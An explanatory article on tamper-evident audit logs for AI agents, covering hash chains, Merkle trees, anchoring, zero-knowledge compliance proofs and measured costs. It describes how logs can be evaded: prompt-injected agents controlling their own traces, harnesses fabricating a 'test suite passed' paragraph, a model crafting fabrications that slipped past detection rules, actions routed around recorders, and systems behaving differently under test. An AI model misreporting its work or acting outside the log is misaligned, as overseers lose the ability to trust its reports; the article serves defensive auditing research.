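# Cryptographically verifiable audit records for AI agents: cost, privacy and zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

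## What a cryptographically verifiable audit record is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software to, for example, read a file, query a database or send an email. The main evidence of what the agent did is a log, which the organisation that runs the agent (its operator) normally keeps and can edit. A cryptographically verifiable audit record is a log with cryptographic data attached that lets an auditor, meaning any outside party that checks a claim about the agent, detect such edits without relying on the operator's word.

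The cryptography takes time and storage. Checking can also expose private information, since an auditor who reads a log to test one rule may see customers' names, prices and business plans. Some techniques, especially zero-knowledge proofs, let an auditor test the rule without reading the log. Much of the subject concerns whether these techniques are practical for agents at scale.

### A payment and the line it leaves

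Consider an agent that pays a firm's invoices. Such agents are common enough that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from an open-source project that defines shared log formats, give a financial transaction as an example of agents' work. In OpenTelemetry's format a tool call carries an identifier, the tool's name and its arguments, and the tool's response carries the same identifier. Trimmed to essentials, a payment might leave this:

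```
time:      2026-12-01 10:02:14
call id:   call_0005
tool:      send_payment
arguments: payee "Hartmann Print", 4,800.00 EUR, invoice 2217
response:  accepted
```

This is ordinary text in an ordinary database. Anyone with write access can change 4,800 to 480 or delete the line, and nothing in the text will show it.

The agent may have that access itself. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that in current monitoring products the code that acts also writes the trace, so an attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that the agent reads) controls both the actions and the trace. The operator also has access, and sometimes has a motive to alter the log. If a manager refused to approve invoice 2217 and the agent paid it anyway, the operator may prefer a log in which the manager agreed, particularly if an insurer, a regulator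 or the agent's owner (the person or company it acts for) will read it next.

An operator is a much stronger adversary than a misbehaving agent. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a recording program that runs beneath the agent on the user's own computer. Its guarantees hold against an agent without special privileges, but not against someone with administrator rights, who can stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the whole log.

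### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice in agent logs, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same output. Someone who keeps only the 32 bytes can therefore check later whether a file is the original.

The inputs have to match byte for byte. Two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order, or write 4800 instead of 4800.00, and the hashes will differ even though nobody tampered with the data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing one binary encoding for every event. It also splits each log line into an event record and a payload. The event record is a small fixed-size entry with a sequence number, the time, the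 tool's name and a hash of the payload. The payload is the full content of the action, here the payee, the amount and the bank's response. The recorder stores it separately and can encrypt it. The integrity checks need only the event records, so an auditor can run them without seeing the payloads.

A digital signature ties a record to a key. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot produce one. Some agent systems instead use an HMAC, a hash mixed with a secret key, which takes less computation. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a design in which the runtime (the software that executes tool calls for the model) issues a receipt for each call. The receipt is an HMAC over the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. This helps an operator who distrusts the model, because the model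 never holds the key and so cannot invent a receipt for a call that never ran. But anyone able to check an HMAC can also forge one, and the runtime belongs to the operator, so the receipts do little for an auditor who distrusts the operator.

A true signature has much the same weakness when the operator holds the private key, because the operator can sign an edited line as easily as the original. Figuera addresses this by having the receiving service, here the bank, sign a receipt of what it observed. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, includes who writes the records in the definition of an auditable claim. A claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies in advance which policy applies, which actions and dates it covers, how the auditor will decide, which records the auditor needs, and who writes each record.

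The choice of signature scheme matters more than it used to. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They published no methods, and said that the findings pose no immediate threat and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards body. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That would include much agent logging. Figuera's receipts use Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, and only one of the rival systems Figuera describes, from Attested Intelligence, lists a post-quantum signature. A post-quantum scheme is the better choice for a new design, although its signatures are longer.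 Structures made only of hashes appear safe on present information, because SLH-DSA, one of the NIST standards, relies on hash functions such as SHA-256.

### Eight events, one edit

Suppose the agent made eight tool calls to process invoice 2217. It read the invoice (event 1), looked up the supplier (2), asked a manager for approval and was refused (3), checked the account balance (4), sent the payment (5), saved the bank's confirmation (6), emailed the supplier (7) and updated the ledger (8).

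In a hash chain, every record after the first contains the hash of the record before it. Suppose someone changes the response in event 3 from "refused" to "approved" and updates record 3 with the new payload's hash. This changes the hash of record 3, but record 4 still contains the old one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, includes a checker that recomputes the chain from its start and reports the first break, here at record 4.

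Nothing comes after record 8, so an edit there breaks no link. When Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a 10,000-event log at ten positions, the chain alone exposed nine of the edits and missed the one to the final event. More seriously, an operator who holds the whole log can hide an edit to record 3 by putting the new L3 into record 4, recomputing L4, putting that into record 5, and so on to the end. Once those five records are rewritten, every link matches even though the log is false.

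A Merkle tree condenses all eight records into one value. The recorder hashes L1 with L2, L3 with L4, and so on, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root R, remains.

```
                    R
            /               \
        P1234               P5678
       /     \             /     \
    P12       P34       P56       P78
   /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
  L1   L2   L3   L4   L5   L6   L7   L8
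```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, define the two kinds of hash as follows, with ‖ for joining end to end:

L5 = H(0x00 ‖ record 5)

P56 = H(0x01 ‖ L5 ‖ L6)

The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off an internal node as a record.

Say the auditor received R soon after the payment and now wants to check event 5. The operator hands over record 5 and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: L6, P78 and P1234. The auditor then computes

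1. L5 from record 5,
2. P56 from L5 and L6,
3. P5678 from P56 and P78,
4. R from P1234 and P5678.

If the last value equals the R in the auditor's files, record 5 was in the log when the operator handed R over. The proof takes 96 bytes, and the auditor has not seen the other seven records.

After the operator alters the approval and repairs the chain, record 5 contains a different L4, and the computation ends in a value other than R. The operator could pass the check by producing the original record 5 with the original three hashes. But that record contains the original L4, which only the original record 4 fits, and record 4 in turn contains the original L3. An auditor who then asks for events 4 and 3 will get either a refusal or a record that does not match.

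Inclusion proofs grow slowly as the log gets longer. Zhang reports 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is fourteen hashes of 32 bytes. With a chain, the auditor has to work through every record between the one in question and the end. The tree also yields a consistency proof, which shows that entries have only been added to the log. After four events the root was P1234, and an auditor who kept that value needs one more hash, P5678, to confirm that R extends it.

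### Anchoring the root

This works only because the auditor held the old root. Anchoring means depositing the current root with a party or on a ledger that the operator does not control. An append-only log may give evidence of tampering, but without anchoring, its readers still have to trust the operator (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026).

A root can be lodged with a timestamping authority, in a transparency log or on a public blockchain. A timestamping authority signs the root together with the time. *Mandato* (2026), a design in which signed mandates limit what an agent may do, uses one, and aims eventually to use providers whose timestamps carry a legal presumption of integrity in the EU. A transparency log is a public append-only Merkle log whose consistency outsiders can check. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show different versions to different clients,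 which is why Figuera wants independent witnesses to countersign it. With a public blockchain, the parties don't need to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built a blockchain version, concede that write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They did not test these alternatives against their own system.

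The operator can rewrite recent records until the next anchor. At one event per second and one anchor per hundred events, that window is 100 seconds. Anchors also don't reveal events that never reached the recorder.

### Checking without seeing

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. A hash alone can reveal an invoice amount because few values are possible. Anyone holding the hash of "4,800.00 EUR" can hash every amount up to a million euros and look for the match. Adding a long random number to the amount before hashing prevents this search. To open the commitment later, the operator reveals the amount and the random number. *Mandato* stores hash commitments to sensitive arguments so that the operator can disclose a value later without keeping personal data in bulk in the log.

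Selective disclosure means revealing chosen entries or fields, with proof that they belong to the committed record, while keeping the rest hidden. The Flight Recorder encrypts each payload with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The recorder derives those keys from a batch key, so someone who obtains the batch key, by subpoena for instance, can read every payload in the batch.

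With a zero-knowledge proof the auditor need not open even the one entry. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, give the general form: a prover convinces a verifier that it knows a secret w, the witness, for which

C(x, w) = y

where x and y are public and C is a circuit, the rule to be tested rewritten as additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. Suppose the firm caps payments at 5,000 euros. "The amount is at most the cap" is a predicate, a precisely stated yes-or-no rule. The public input x holds the commitment and the cap, and the witness w holds 4,800 and the random number. The circuit checks that w opens the commitment and that the amount does not exceed the cap, and y = 1 means that both hold. The auditor learns that the payment was within the cap and does not learn the amount. Rewriting everything as arithmetic,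 the hash function included, is what makes such proofs expensive to produce.

Another way to do this is with an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment in a processor that can attest which program it is running. The program could read the unencrypted payloads, test the rule and release only the answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues also propose, as future work, running the gateway that handles all tool calls inside an enclave, so that the operator cannot easily route actions around the recorder. In both cases the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and assume that no side channel leaks data.

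### What each party wants

The operator wants to prove good conduct while keeping its customers, prices, prompts and models confidential. Scaramuzza and colleagues treat this as the central conflict of AI auditing, because regulators ask for transparency but disclosure can compromise what the operator has to protect.

The owner wants to see everything the agent did on their behalf and wants few others to see it. A firm that runs its own invoice agent is both owner and operator, but the two are different parties when the agent runs on somebody else's servers. Figuera designs for this second case. The bank encrypts its receipt to the owner's key before publishing it, so that neither the operator nor the public log's keeper can read it.

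The auditor wants enough evidence to reach a verdict but often prefers not to hold more than that, since storing other firms' payment data is a liability.

The people whose data the log contains, such as the supplier's bookkeeper or a customer named in an email, generally want less recorded and more erased, but nobody asks them about the log's design. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* require software that captures prompts and outputs to offer a way to turn capture off, and list users' personal data as the first reason. The split between record and payload makes erasure easier to reconcile with a log that nobody may alter. *aiAuthZ* deletes encrypted payloads after the retention period but keeps the rows, and the chain still verifies because it covers hashes of the content, not the encrypted text.

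### Three costs and one fleet

Latency is the time recording adds before the agent can continue. Work the operator can do afterwards, such as anchoring a root or producing a proof for next month's audit, takes machine time but adds no latency. Storage is the number of bytes the operator must keep for event records, payloads, signatures and whatever the proofs require. Information exposed is whatever a party learns beyond the answer to its question. Event records can show which tool the agent used and when, even if the payloads are encrypted. Information exposed has no agreed unit, so comparisons of systems can easily omit it.

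These costs are easier to compare for a hypothetical fleet of agents that makes one million tool calls a day and keeps its records for six months, the minimum that Zhang cites from the EU AI Act for high-risk systems. The fleet averages between eleven and twelve calls a second and, counting six months as 183 days, has 183 million event records in store at any time. With one Merkle tree a day, an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. With a single tree for the whole period, it would need 28, or 896 bytes. Anchoring once every hundred events would mean 10,000 anchors a day, about one every nine seconds. Each byte added to the event record adds 183 megabytes to the store, and each millisecond of delay per call adds about 17 minutes of waiting a day across the fleet.

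## What signatures and proofs can and cannot establish

Whether that overhead is justified depends on what an auditor can conclude from a log that passes every check. Hash chains, anchored roots and zero-knowledge proofs all apply to the entries somebody put in the log. Whether those entries match what the agent did is a separate question, and much is known in theory about when an auditor can answer it.

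### Before and after a compromise

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, consider a machine that keeps a log and that an attacker may one day take over. They want the entries from before the takeover to survive it, so they give the machine a secret key that changes with every entry. Write A(j) for the key at entry j and Y(j) for the running hash of the log up to that entry. The machine stores

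Z(j) = HMAC(A(j), Y(j))

and then computes the next key,

A(j+1) = H(A(j))

and destroys the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting key A(0), so it can recompute all the later keys and check every Z. An attacker who arrives after entry t finds only A(t+1). Getting A(t) from it would mean running the hash function backwards, so the attacker cannot forge a replacement for any entry up to t.

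The method does not protect entries after t. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of the work, explains that from then on the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography also cannot stop the attacker from deleting old entries. At best, the trusted machine detects the deletion when it next sees the log. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out that key changes alone do not reveal entries cut from the end, and that detecting this requires an authentication code over the whole file. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) argues that a damaged log can still be useful, since an auditor can often extract the intact entries from before the attack.

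Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt the same boundary for their agent recorder. It suits an operator who fears a hijacked agent, because if the takeover happens on Tuesday, Monday's entries can still be trusted. It helps an auditor who distrusts the operator much less. The operator has controlled the machine since before the first entry and can keep A(0) instead of destroying it, so in effect the compromise precedes the whole log. Anchoring still helps by holding the operator to one version of events from the moment of the anchor, but that version may have been false when the operator wrote it.

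### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao considers what this means for firms' claims about their agents. "Our agent is safe" fails the test for an auditable claim because it specifies no policy, period or records. The test adapts a step from ordinary assurance work, in which practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept an engagement.

An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authentic action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as an approval, establishing it requires that the record that should contain the item be complete for the period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one conformed. Otherwise the claim is undecidable,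 and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao gives an invented teaching example in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. This version is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch at once.

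Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and hashes each attachment itself.

| What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's configuration, with an approval step and no limit on recipients | Claim undecidable: a configuration records no emails |
| Email tx-19: the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway the delivery at 10:02:15, with matching recipient and hash | This email met the policy |
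| Email tx-23: a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in the server's complete log | Claim contradicted |
| Email tx-31: no grant in the agent's log, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | This email undecidable |
| A signed, hash-chained agent log that verifies and lists three emails, while the gateway lists four | Fourth email undecidable |

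Email tx-23 alone refutes the claim for the whole of March. The confirmation does not change this, because the agent's own interface wrote it and the policy requires a grant from the server. The records for email tx-19 are faultless, but they support the claim only for that email. To support the claim for the whole month, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant and know that no email could leave by another route.

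The fourth email has at least three possible explanations, and the agent's log verifies under each of them. The agent may have sent the email through a path it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

### Why a signed log cannot support full compliance

Zhao proves that this limit is general. In the model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes and signs its own records. It may omit actions but never invents them. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

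Take a rule that reads only the audited party's records, and a history w in which the claim is true. Now imagine a history w′ that is identical except that the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of the log. Writing r for the records the rule reads,

r(w) = r(w′)

so the rule must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in w′ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w, which leaves "undecidable". And if the claim was false to begin with, "supported" is wrong anyway. A sound rule therefore never returns "supported" on such records. Adding signatures, hash chains or independently held checkpoints changes nothing, since all of them are computed from the entries the operator submitted and the missing email is not among those.

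Records can disprove the claim that every in-scope action had a grant more easily than they can prove it. If the records show an in-scope action and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records.

The proof is short, and the result depends mostly on how the model is set up. The model optimistically assumes that operators never invent actions. Dropping that assumption leaves the impossibility result intact, since an operator who can invent actions can still omit them. But it would weaken the contradiction, because the verdict on tx-23 relies on the agent's own entry to show that the agent sent the email, rather than somebody else with access to the account.

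Soundness is also a strict demand. Zhao does not consider the weaker assurance that financial auditors give, which relies on samples and materiality thresholds and stops short of certainty. A signed and anchored log does make full compliance slightly more likely. Once the operator has anchored the root, it can no longer drop a violation it discovers later, so anything it wants to hide has to stay out of the log from the start. But if a dishonest operator or an ordinary bug does keep entries out, the log verifies just as an honest one would, and the auditor cannot detect the omission from the check.

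### False logs that verified

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied harnesses, the programs that run coding agents, pass messages between the model and its tools, and write the log. The experiment gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own log and then made it falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider did not save the model's first reply. In another 14, it appended a paragraph the model never produced, which stated that the whole test suite had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

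Meanwhile, a separate process outside the harness's control kept a ledger of each model request and reply, each process started and each file changed. The researchers compared the ledger and the log mechanically in both directions. Anything in the ledger but missing from the log was an omission, and anything in the log with no counterpart in the ledger was a fabrication or a rewrite. The comparison found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications, and flagged nothing in 28 untouched aider logs.

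The chain was almost bound to score zero, because it hashes whatever it receives from the harness. The ledger's perfect score came on what Dai and colleagues call the easiest of their tests, since they knew in advance what was false. Their harder tests are better evidence of whether the method would work for an auditor. The checks caught 64 of 66 altered logs and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean ones in a set of 84 runs with another vendor's model, under comparison rules fixed before any of the logs existed. In an earlier set, the checks caught 109 of 115 altered logs, but the false-alarm rate is unclear because they flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs until the researchers added exemptions, some of them after reading those logs.

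A model was also given the rules and asked to produce fabrications that they would not catch. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same log succeeded. After a one-line fix, all 50 attempts in a second round failed, but the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved logs. All but two were missing for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument, and those two remain unexplained. Rejected calls do no damage, but anyone using the log to find out what the model had tried to do would get a wrong answer.

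Reading a log more carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second account of the same events. The best of three AI models detected 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Dai and colleagues assume that the harness may lie but that whoever runs the ledger is honest, which matters to an auditor who distrusts the operator. To check the ledger, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched byte for byte. Such copies are a promising source for an auditor, at least for what passed between agent and model. The tests covered five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about agents that do other work, such as paying invoices.

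### Actions that never reach the log

Zhao's proof does not mention zero-knowledge proofs, but the same argument applies to them. An auditor who sees only a proof about the entries under the root R learns less than one who reads every entry, so they cannot answer any question that the full log leaves open.

Log completeness, meaning that the log recorded every relevant action, is the clearest example of what signatures and proofs cannot establish. Suppose the firm proves that every payment under R was at most 5,000 euros. If the agent also made a 50,000-euro payment by a route that bypasses the recorder, the proof is still valid because no entry under R contains that payment.

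An independent record narrows this gap. For payments, a bank statement would show the extra payment. Figuera proposes signed receipts, which would serve the same purpose for calls to any service willing to issue them, but puts their adoption in 2026 at zero. If the agent acts elsewhere, no receipt exists, and the owner cannot tell whether the agent was active or idle. A service that colludes with the operator can also sign false receipts.

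Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, offer a different reply: a firm can obtain log completeness by controlling who holds the credentials to act. In their design the model only proposes actions. A gateway allows or denies each one, a component called the effector carries it out, and a recorder keeps the log. They assume that

1. only the effector's credentials can commit a lasting change inside a declared boundary,
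2. before each change the effector sends an event to the recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgement,
3. no other credentials can commit such a change, and
4. nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

It follows that for every change m inside the boundary there is an event e with

Seal(e) < Commit(m)

that is, the recorder sealed the event before the change took effect. Assumptions 1 and 3 force every change through the effector, 2 makes the effector log it beforehand, and 4 rules out a forged acknowledgement.

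The lemma is correct and compatible with Zhao's result. Zhao's impossibility proof depends on a violation that could happen without changing any independent record, and the four assumptions rule that out. But the record is independent only if someone other than the audited party runs the effector and the recorder. Rhodes and Kang's adversary can take over the model and try to get around the gateway. An operator that owns all the components can also rewrite the effector to skip the logging step, or issue itself a second payment credential.

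Against such an operator, the lemma lets an auditor ask who can move money from the account instead of whether the log is complete. The auditor can get the answer from the bank, which knows which keys may authorise payments. The same control over account access would have helped with the fourth email, which stayed undecidable because the account the gateway saw was shared.

Leaked credentials break the assumptions, and Rhodes and Kang count them in their overall bound. The probability that an adversary gets a false history accepted is at most

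negl + ε(trace) + ε(inputs) + ε(clock)

where negl is the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography and the other terms are the chances that a change escapes the record, that an action depends on an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock fails. They give no values for these, and say that operational controls determine them. In a firm with old service accounts and shared passwords, ε(trace) could easily swamp everything else.

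Their experiment does not test that term. Over 10,000 trials, they injected actions that skipped the gateway, and their validator rejected every one. It could reject them because they were logged without a gateway decision. A payment made with a stolen credential leaves no event in the log, so the validator cannot reject it.

The lemma has two smaller limits. First, it covers only lasting changes, while the assumption it is meant to replace also covers external effects such as emails, so a firm would have to extend the credential rule to its mail system. Second, the recorder seals each event before it happens, so the log may show a payment that then failed, and only the bank can confirm the failure.

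Forcing all of an agent's network traffic through a logging proxy is feasible, at least in a sandbox. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 runs to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection outside the proxy succeeded. This is harder for a firm whose agents use dozens of services.

### Entries that a query leaves out

Even when a log is complete, an inclusion proof cannot show that the log's keeper returned every entry that matched the auditor's query. In Figuera's example, a keeper returns ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten pass every check. The omission may be innocent. The keeper's search index may not cover the field in question, or the auditor may have queried only one log when some of the receipts were in another.

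Suppose the auditor wants to know whether payments to Hartmann Print stayed under 20,000 euros for the quarter. If the operator chooses which payments to feed into a zero-knowledge proof, it can leave out half of them and still prove a true statement about the rest. Unlike the other gaps, this one can be closed inside the proof, by having the circuit go through every entry under the root and add up the payments to Hartmann Print. The work then grows with the size of the whole log, which is 183 million entries for six months of the fleet's calls.

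Figuera lists three remedies that need no such proof. The log's operator can sign a statement that the returned set is complete as of a given tree size. The auditor can download and search the whole log, which is expensive and exposes any unencrypted data. Or the services can submit each receipt to several independent logs, so that hiding a receipt would require all the logs' operators to collude.

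### Wrong values in valid records

Source integrity means that the value used in a proof is the true value in the system of record. Gopalakrishna (2026) explains in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* that a proof cannot establish this, because it binds a statement to the committed value without showing that the value came from the system of record. If the invoice agent commits to 4,800 euros when the bank has debited 48,000, the firm can still validly prove that the committed amount is below the cap.

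The remedy is to have the source authenticate the value. Gopalakrishna prefers to run the program that generates proofs beside the system of record, which signs the commitment. Alternatively, the system can give the agent the value and a signature over the commitment's opening, so the agent sees the value but cannot substitute another. An enclave can also attest which program read the value, and Gopalakrishna ties this attestation to the proof. The attestation does not establish what data the host machine gave the program, unless the program opens its own encrypted connection to the source.

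On 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed the output of any failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The agent then unknowingly reported the false result, which also appeared in the ledger of model traffic. But the ledger also held the test process's exit code, which was recorded closer to the event and exposed the change on all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

### A different system in production

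Deployment integrity means that the system the auditor examined is the one running in production. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that AI systems could behave differently under test than in use, as the software in Volkswagen cars did in the emissions scandal of 2015. Their framework can prove that an approved model produced a given output from approved input. The proof covers only that computation, so the firm could still serve customers with another model, or with the same model and the approval step switched off.

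Narrowing this gap requires tying each production action to the system that took it. Zhao proposes that run records identify the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval gate, so that an auditor can compare them with the documented versions. Rhodes and Kang hash the versions of the planner, the policy and the tools into every event. Under either scheme, the operator could still report one version and run another.

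Attestation makes that harder, because the hardware signs a measurement of the program it has loaded. Every rebuild changes the measurement, so the firm has to register the new one. An attested program can still take an unauthorised series of actions, as Rhodes and Kang note, so the auditor also needs the action log.

An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it, so a firm could run an attested agent for the auditor and an unattested one for some of its customers. Gopalakrishna proposes refusing any governed action that arrives without a valid proof, because a proof cannot constrain a service that can be reached without one. For payments, this means that the bank, or a gateway the firm cannot bypass, has to check the proof.

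## Measured cost of signing, storing and verifying agent logs

Published measurements of verifiable recording range from under a microsecond to about 1.3 milliseconds per event. A model call usually takes seconds, so the delay would rarely be noticeable. Nearly all of these figures come from prototypes on a single machine, and they don't all measure the same thing. For the hypothetical fleet making a million calls a day, cryptography is a small part of the cost, which depends far more on how often the operator anchors the logs to a public blockchain and how much of each payload it keeps.

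### Agent Flight Recorder, layer by layer

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their recorder in five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. They ran each configuration 30 times on a synthetic stream of 10,000 tool calls, using one Apple computer.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
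| Adds fixed fields and binary encoding | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| Adds hash chain | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
| Adds a Merkle tree per 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Adds anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 µs and 512 bytes per event in total, although the paper's abstract describes these figures as what it "adds". An operator who already keeps a plain log would add about 27 µs and 240 bytes. The 27 µs understates the time the cryptography takes, because the binary encoding is 14 µs faster than Python's JSON writer. Compared with the same record without integrity protection, the chain, tree and anchoring add about 42 µs and 36 bytes.

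Most of the extra storage therefore holds content. The fixed fields record the proposed action, the guardrail's verdict, the human approver, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent had read, the software versions and any delegating agent. They make a log much easier to search. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search of the plain log for guardrail decisions returned 79 events, of which only one was relevant. A lookup in the right field returned only that event. An operator could get this benefit without cryptography. The single byte added by the hash chain is odd, since a SHA-256 link takes 32 bytes. The record probably already had space for the link before the chain was switched on, in which case the cryptography takes closer to 70 bytes than 36.

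The 30 ms at the 99th percentile comes from closing batches. On every hundredth event, the recorder builds the Merkle tree and chains its root to the previous one, which takes about 4 ms, then builds and signs a blockchain transaction, which takes about 26 ms more. These events are too rare to affect the median. Averaged over the batch, however, 30 ms comes to 300 µs per event, six times the median, so the median leaves out most of the recorder's work. A production system would submit the transaction in the background, so the agent would not have to wait for all of this work. The measurement also excludes network time.

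Bindschaedler and colleagues repeated the timing on five real runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. A plain log took 2.4 µs, and the full system added about 14 µs. Both were lower than before because real events filled fewer fields. But the five runs contained only 38 events in total, too few to fill one batch, and included no approvals or delegations.

The tampering test covered edits, deletions, reordering and forks, each at ten positions in the log. A fork here means two versions of a log that share a beginning and then diverge, so an operator could show each version to a different auditor.

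| Attack | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The Merkle tree detects the change to the final event, which the chain misses, because closing the batch fixed every event's hash. Each branch of a fork is internally consistent, so only a comparison with roots held elsewhere reveals the fork. These results follow from the design, and the test mainly confirms that the code has no bug. The middle column assumes that the attacker cannot rebuild the tree, but an operator with the whole log can do so until a root leaves the operator's control.

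### Recorders with simpler or slower designs

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a Python library that keeps a hash chain without signatures. The library took 22.4 µs to record an event, compared with 0.24 µs to append the same data to a list in memory. Verification took about 12 µs per event, or 1.21 seconds for 100,000 events. Recording time rose from about 27 µs per event in a 10,000-event log to 39 µs in a 100,000-event log, although Nakrani calls it effectively constant.

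*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a system for agents that work across organisations, chains each log entry and signs it with Ed25519 in 23.6 µs, averaged over 5,000 repetitions on a laptop. This suggests that signing every entry need not take longer than AuditWeave does, though the results are only loosely comparable because the machines differ. At this scale, the surrounding code seems to affect the time as much as the signature does. As with other bare chains, entries cut from the end of ATI's log cannot be detected from the log itself.

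PunkGo, Zhang's recorder, is much slower. On a desktop PC with a fast solid-state drive, a read takes a median of 0.67 ms and an action that changes something about 1.27 ms. Zhang attributes most of this time to storage, because PunkGo commits each event to a database and updates its Merkle tree before it returns a receipt. It handles about 400 actions a second, and the fleet averages fewer than twelve, which suggests ample spare capacity.

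The suggestion is misleading because Zhang measured throughput in five-second runs on fresh databases, and each test log held only about 2,000 events. PunkGo loads every stored hash whenever it commits an event, so each commit takes longer than the one before. A planned test with 100,000 entries proved impractical, and the fleet would reach that size in under two and a half hours. Loading only the hashes on the path to the root would fix this, and Zhang names it as the critical improvement. Until that change is made, the figure of 400 actions a second applies to a personal agent with a short log.

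### Receipts signed by the called service

All these recorders run on the operator's side or on the user's machine. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the service that the agent calls does the recording instead. The steps for a payment are as follows.

1. The owner obtains an authorisation token for the agent. The token contains the owner's public encryption key and a list of acceptable public logs, and its issuer signs the whole, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
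2. The agent presents the token to the bank. The bank checks the issuer's signature, then makes or refuses the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt to the owner's key, signs it with its own, and sends it to one of the logs.
4. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, checks the inclusion proof and the bank's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

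Someone who steals the bank's signing key can put any date on a false receipt but cannot choose when the log adds it. After the bank revokes the key, the owner therefore rejects every receipt logged after the revocation, whatever its date. Receipts that the thief logged before the revocation still pass.

A receipt takes 467 bytes, including 234 for the content, 112 for the header, 64 for the signature and 48 for the encryption. Its size is the same regardless of the action's size, because it contains only hashes of the input and output. On a laptop, creating a receipt took 0.45 ms at the median and 1.5 ms at the 99th percentile. Verifying one took about 0.3 ms, so an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processor time.

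The bank does the work of creating the receipts and gets little in return. A service that issued 1,000 receipts a second would use nearly half a processor core to create them. Figuera's test used a mock log inside the same program, so it did not measure submission to a real log. A service could answer the agent at once and submit receipts in the background, but until a submission goes through, only the service has a copy of the receipt.

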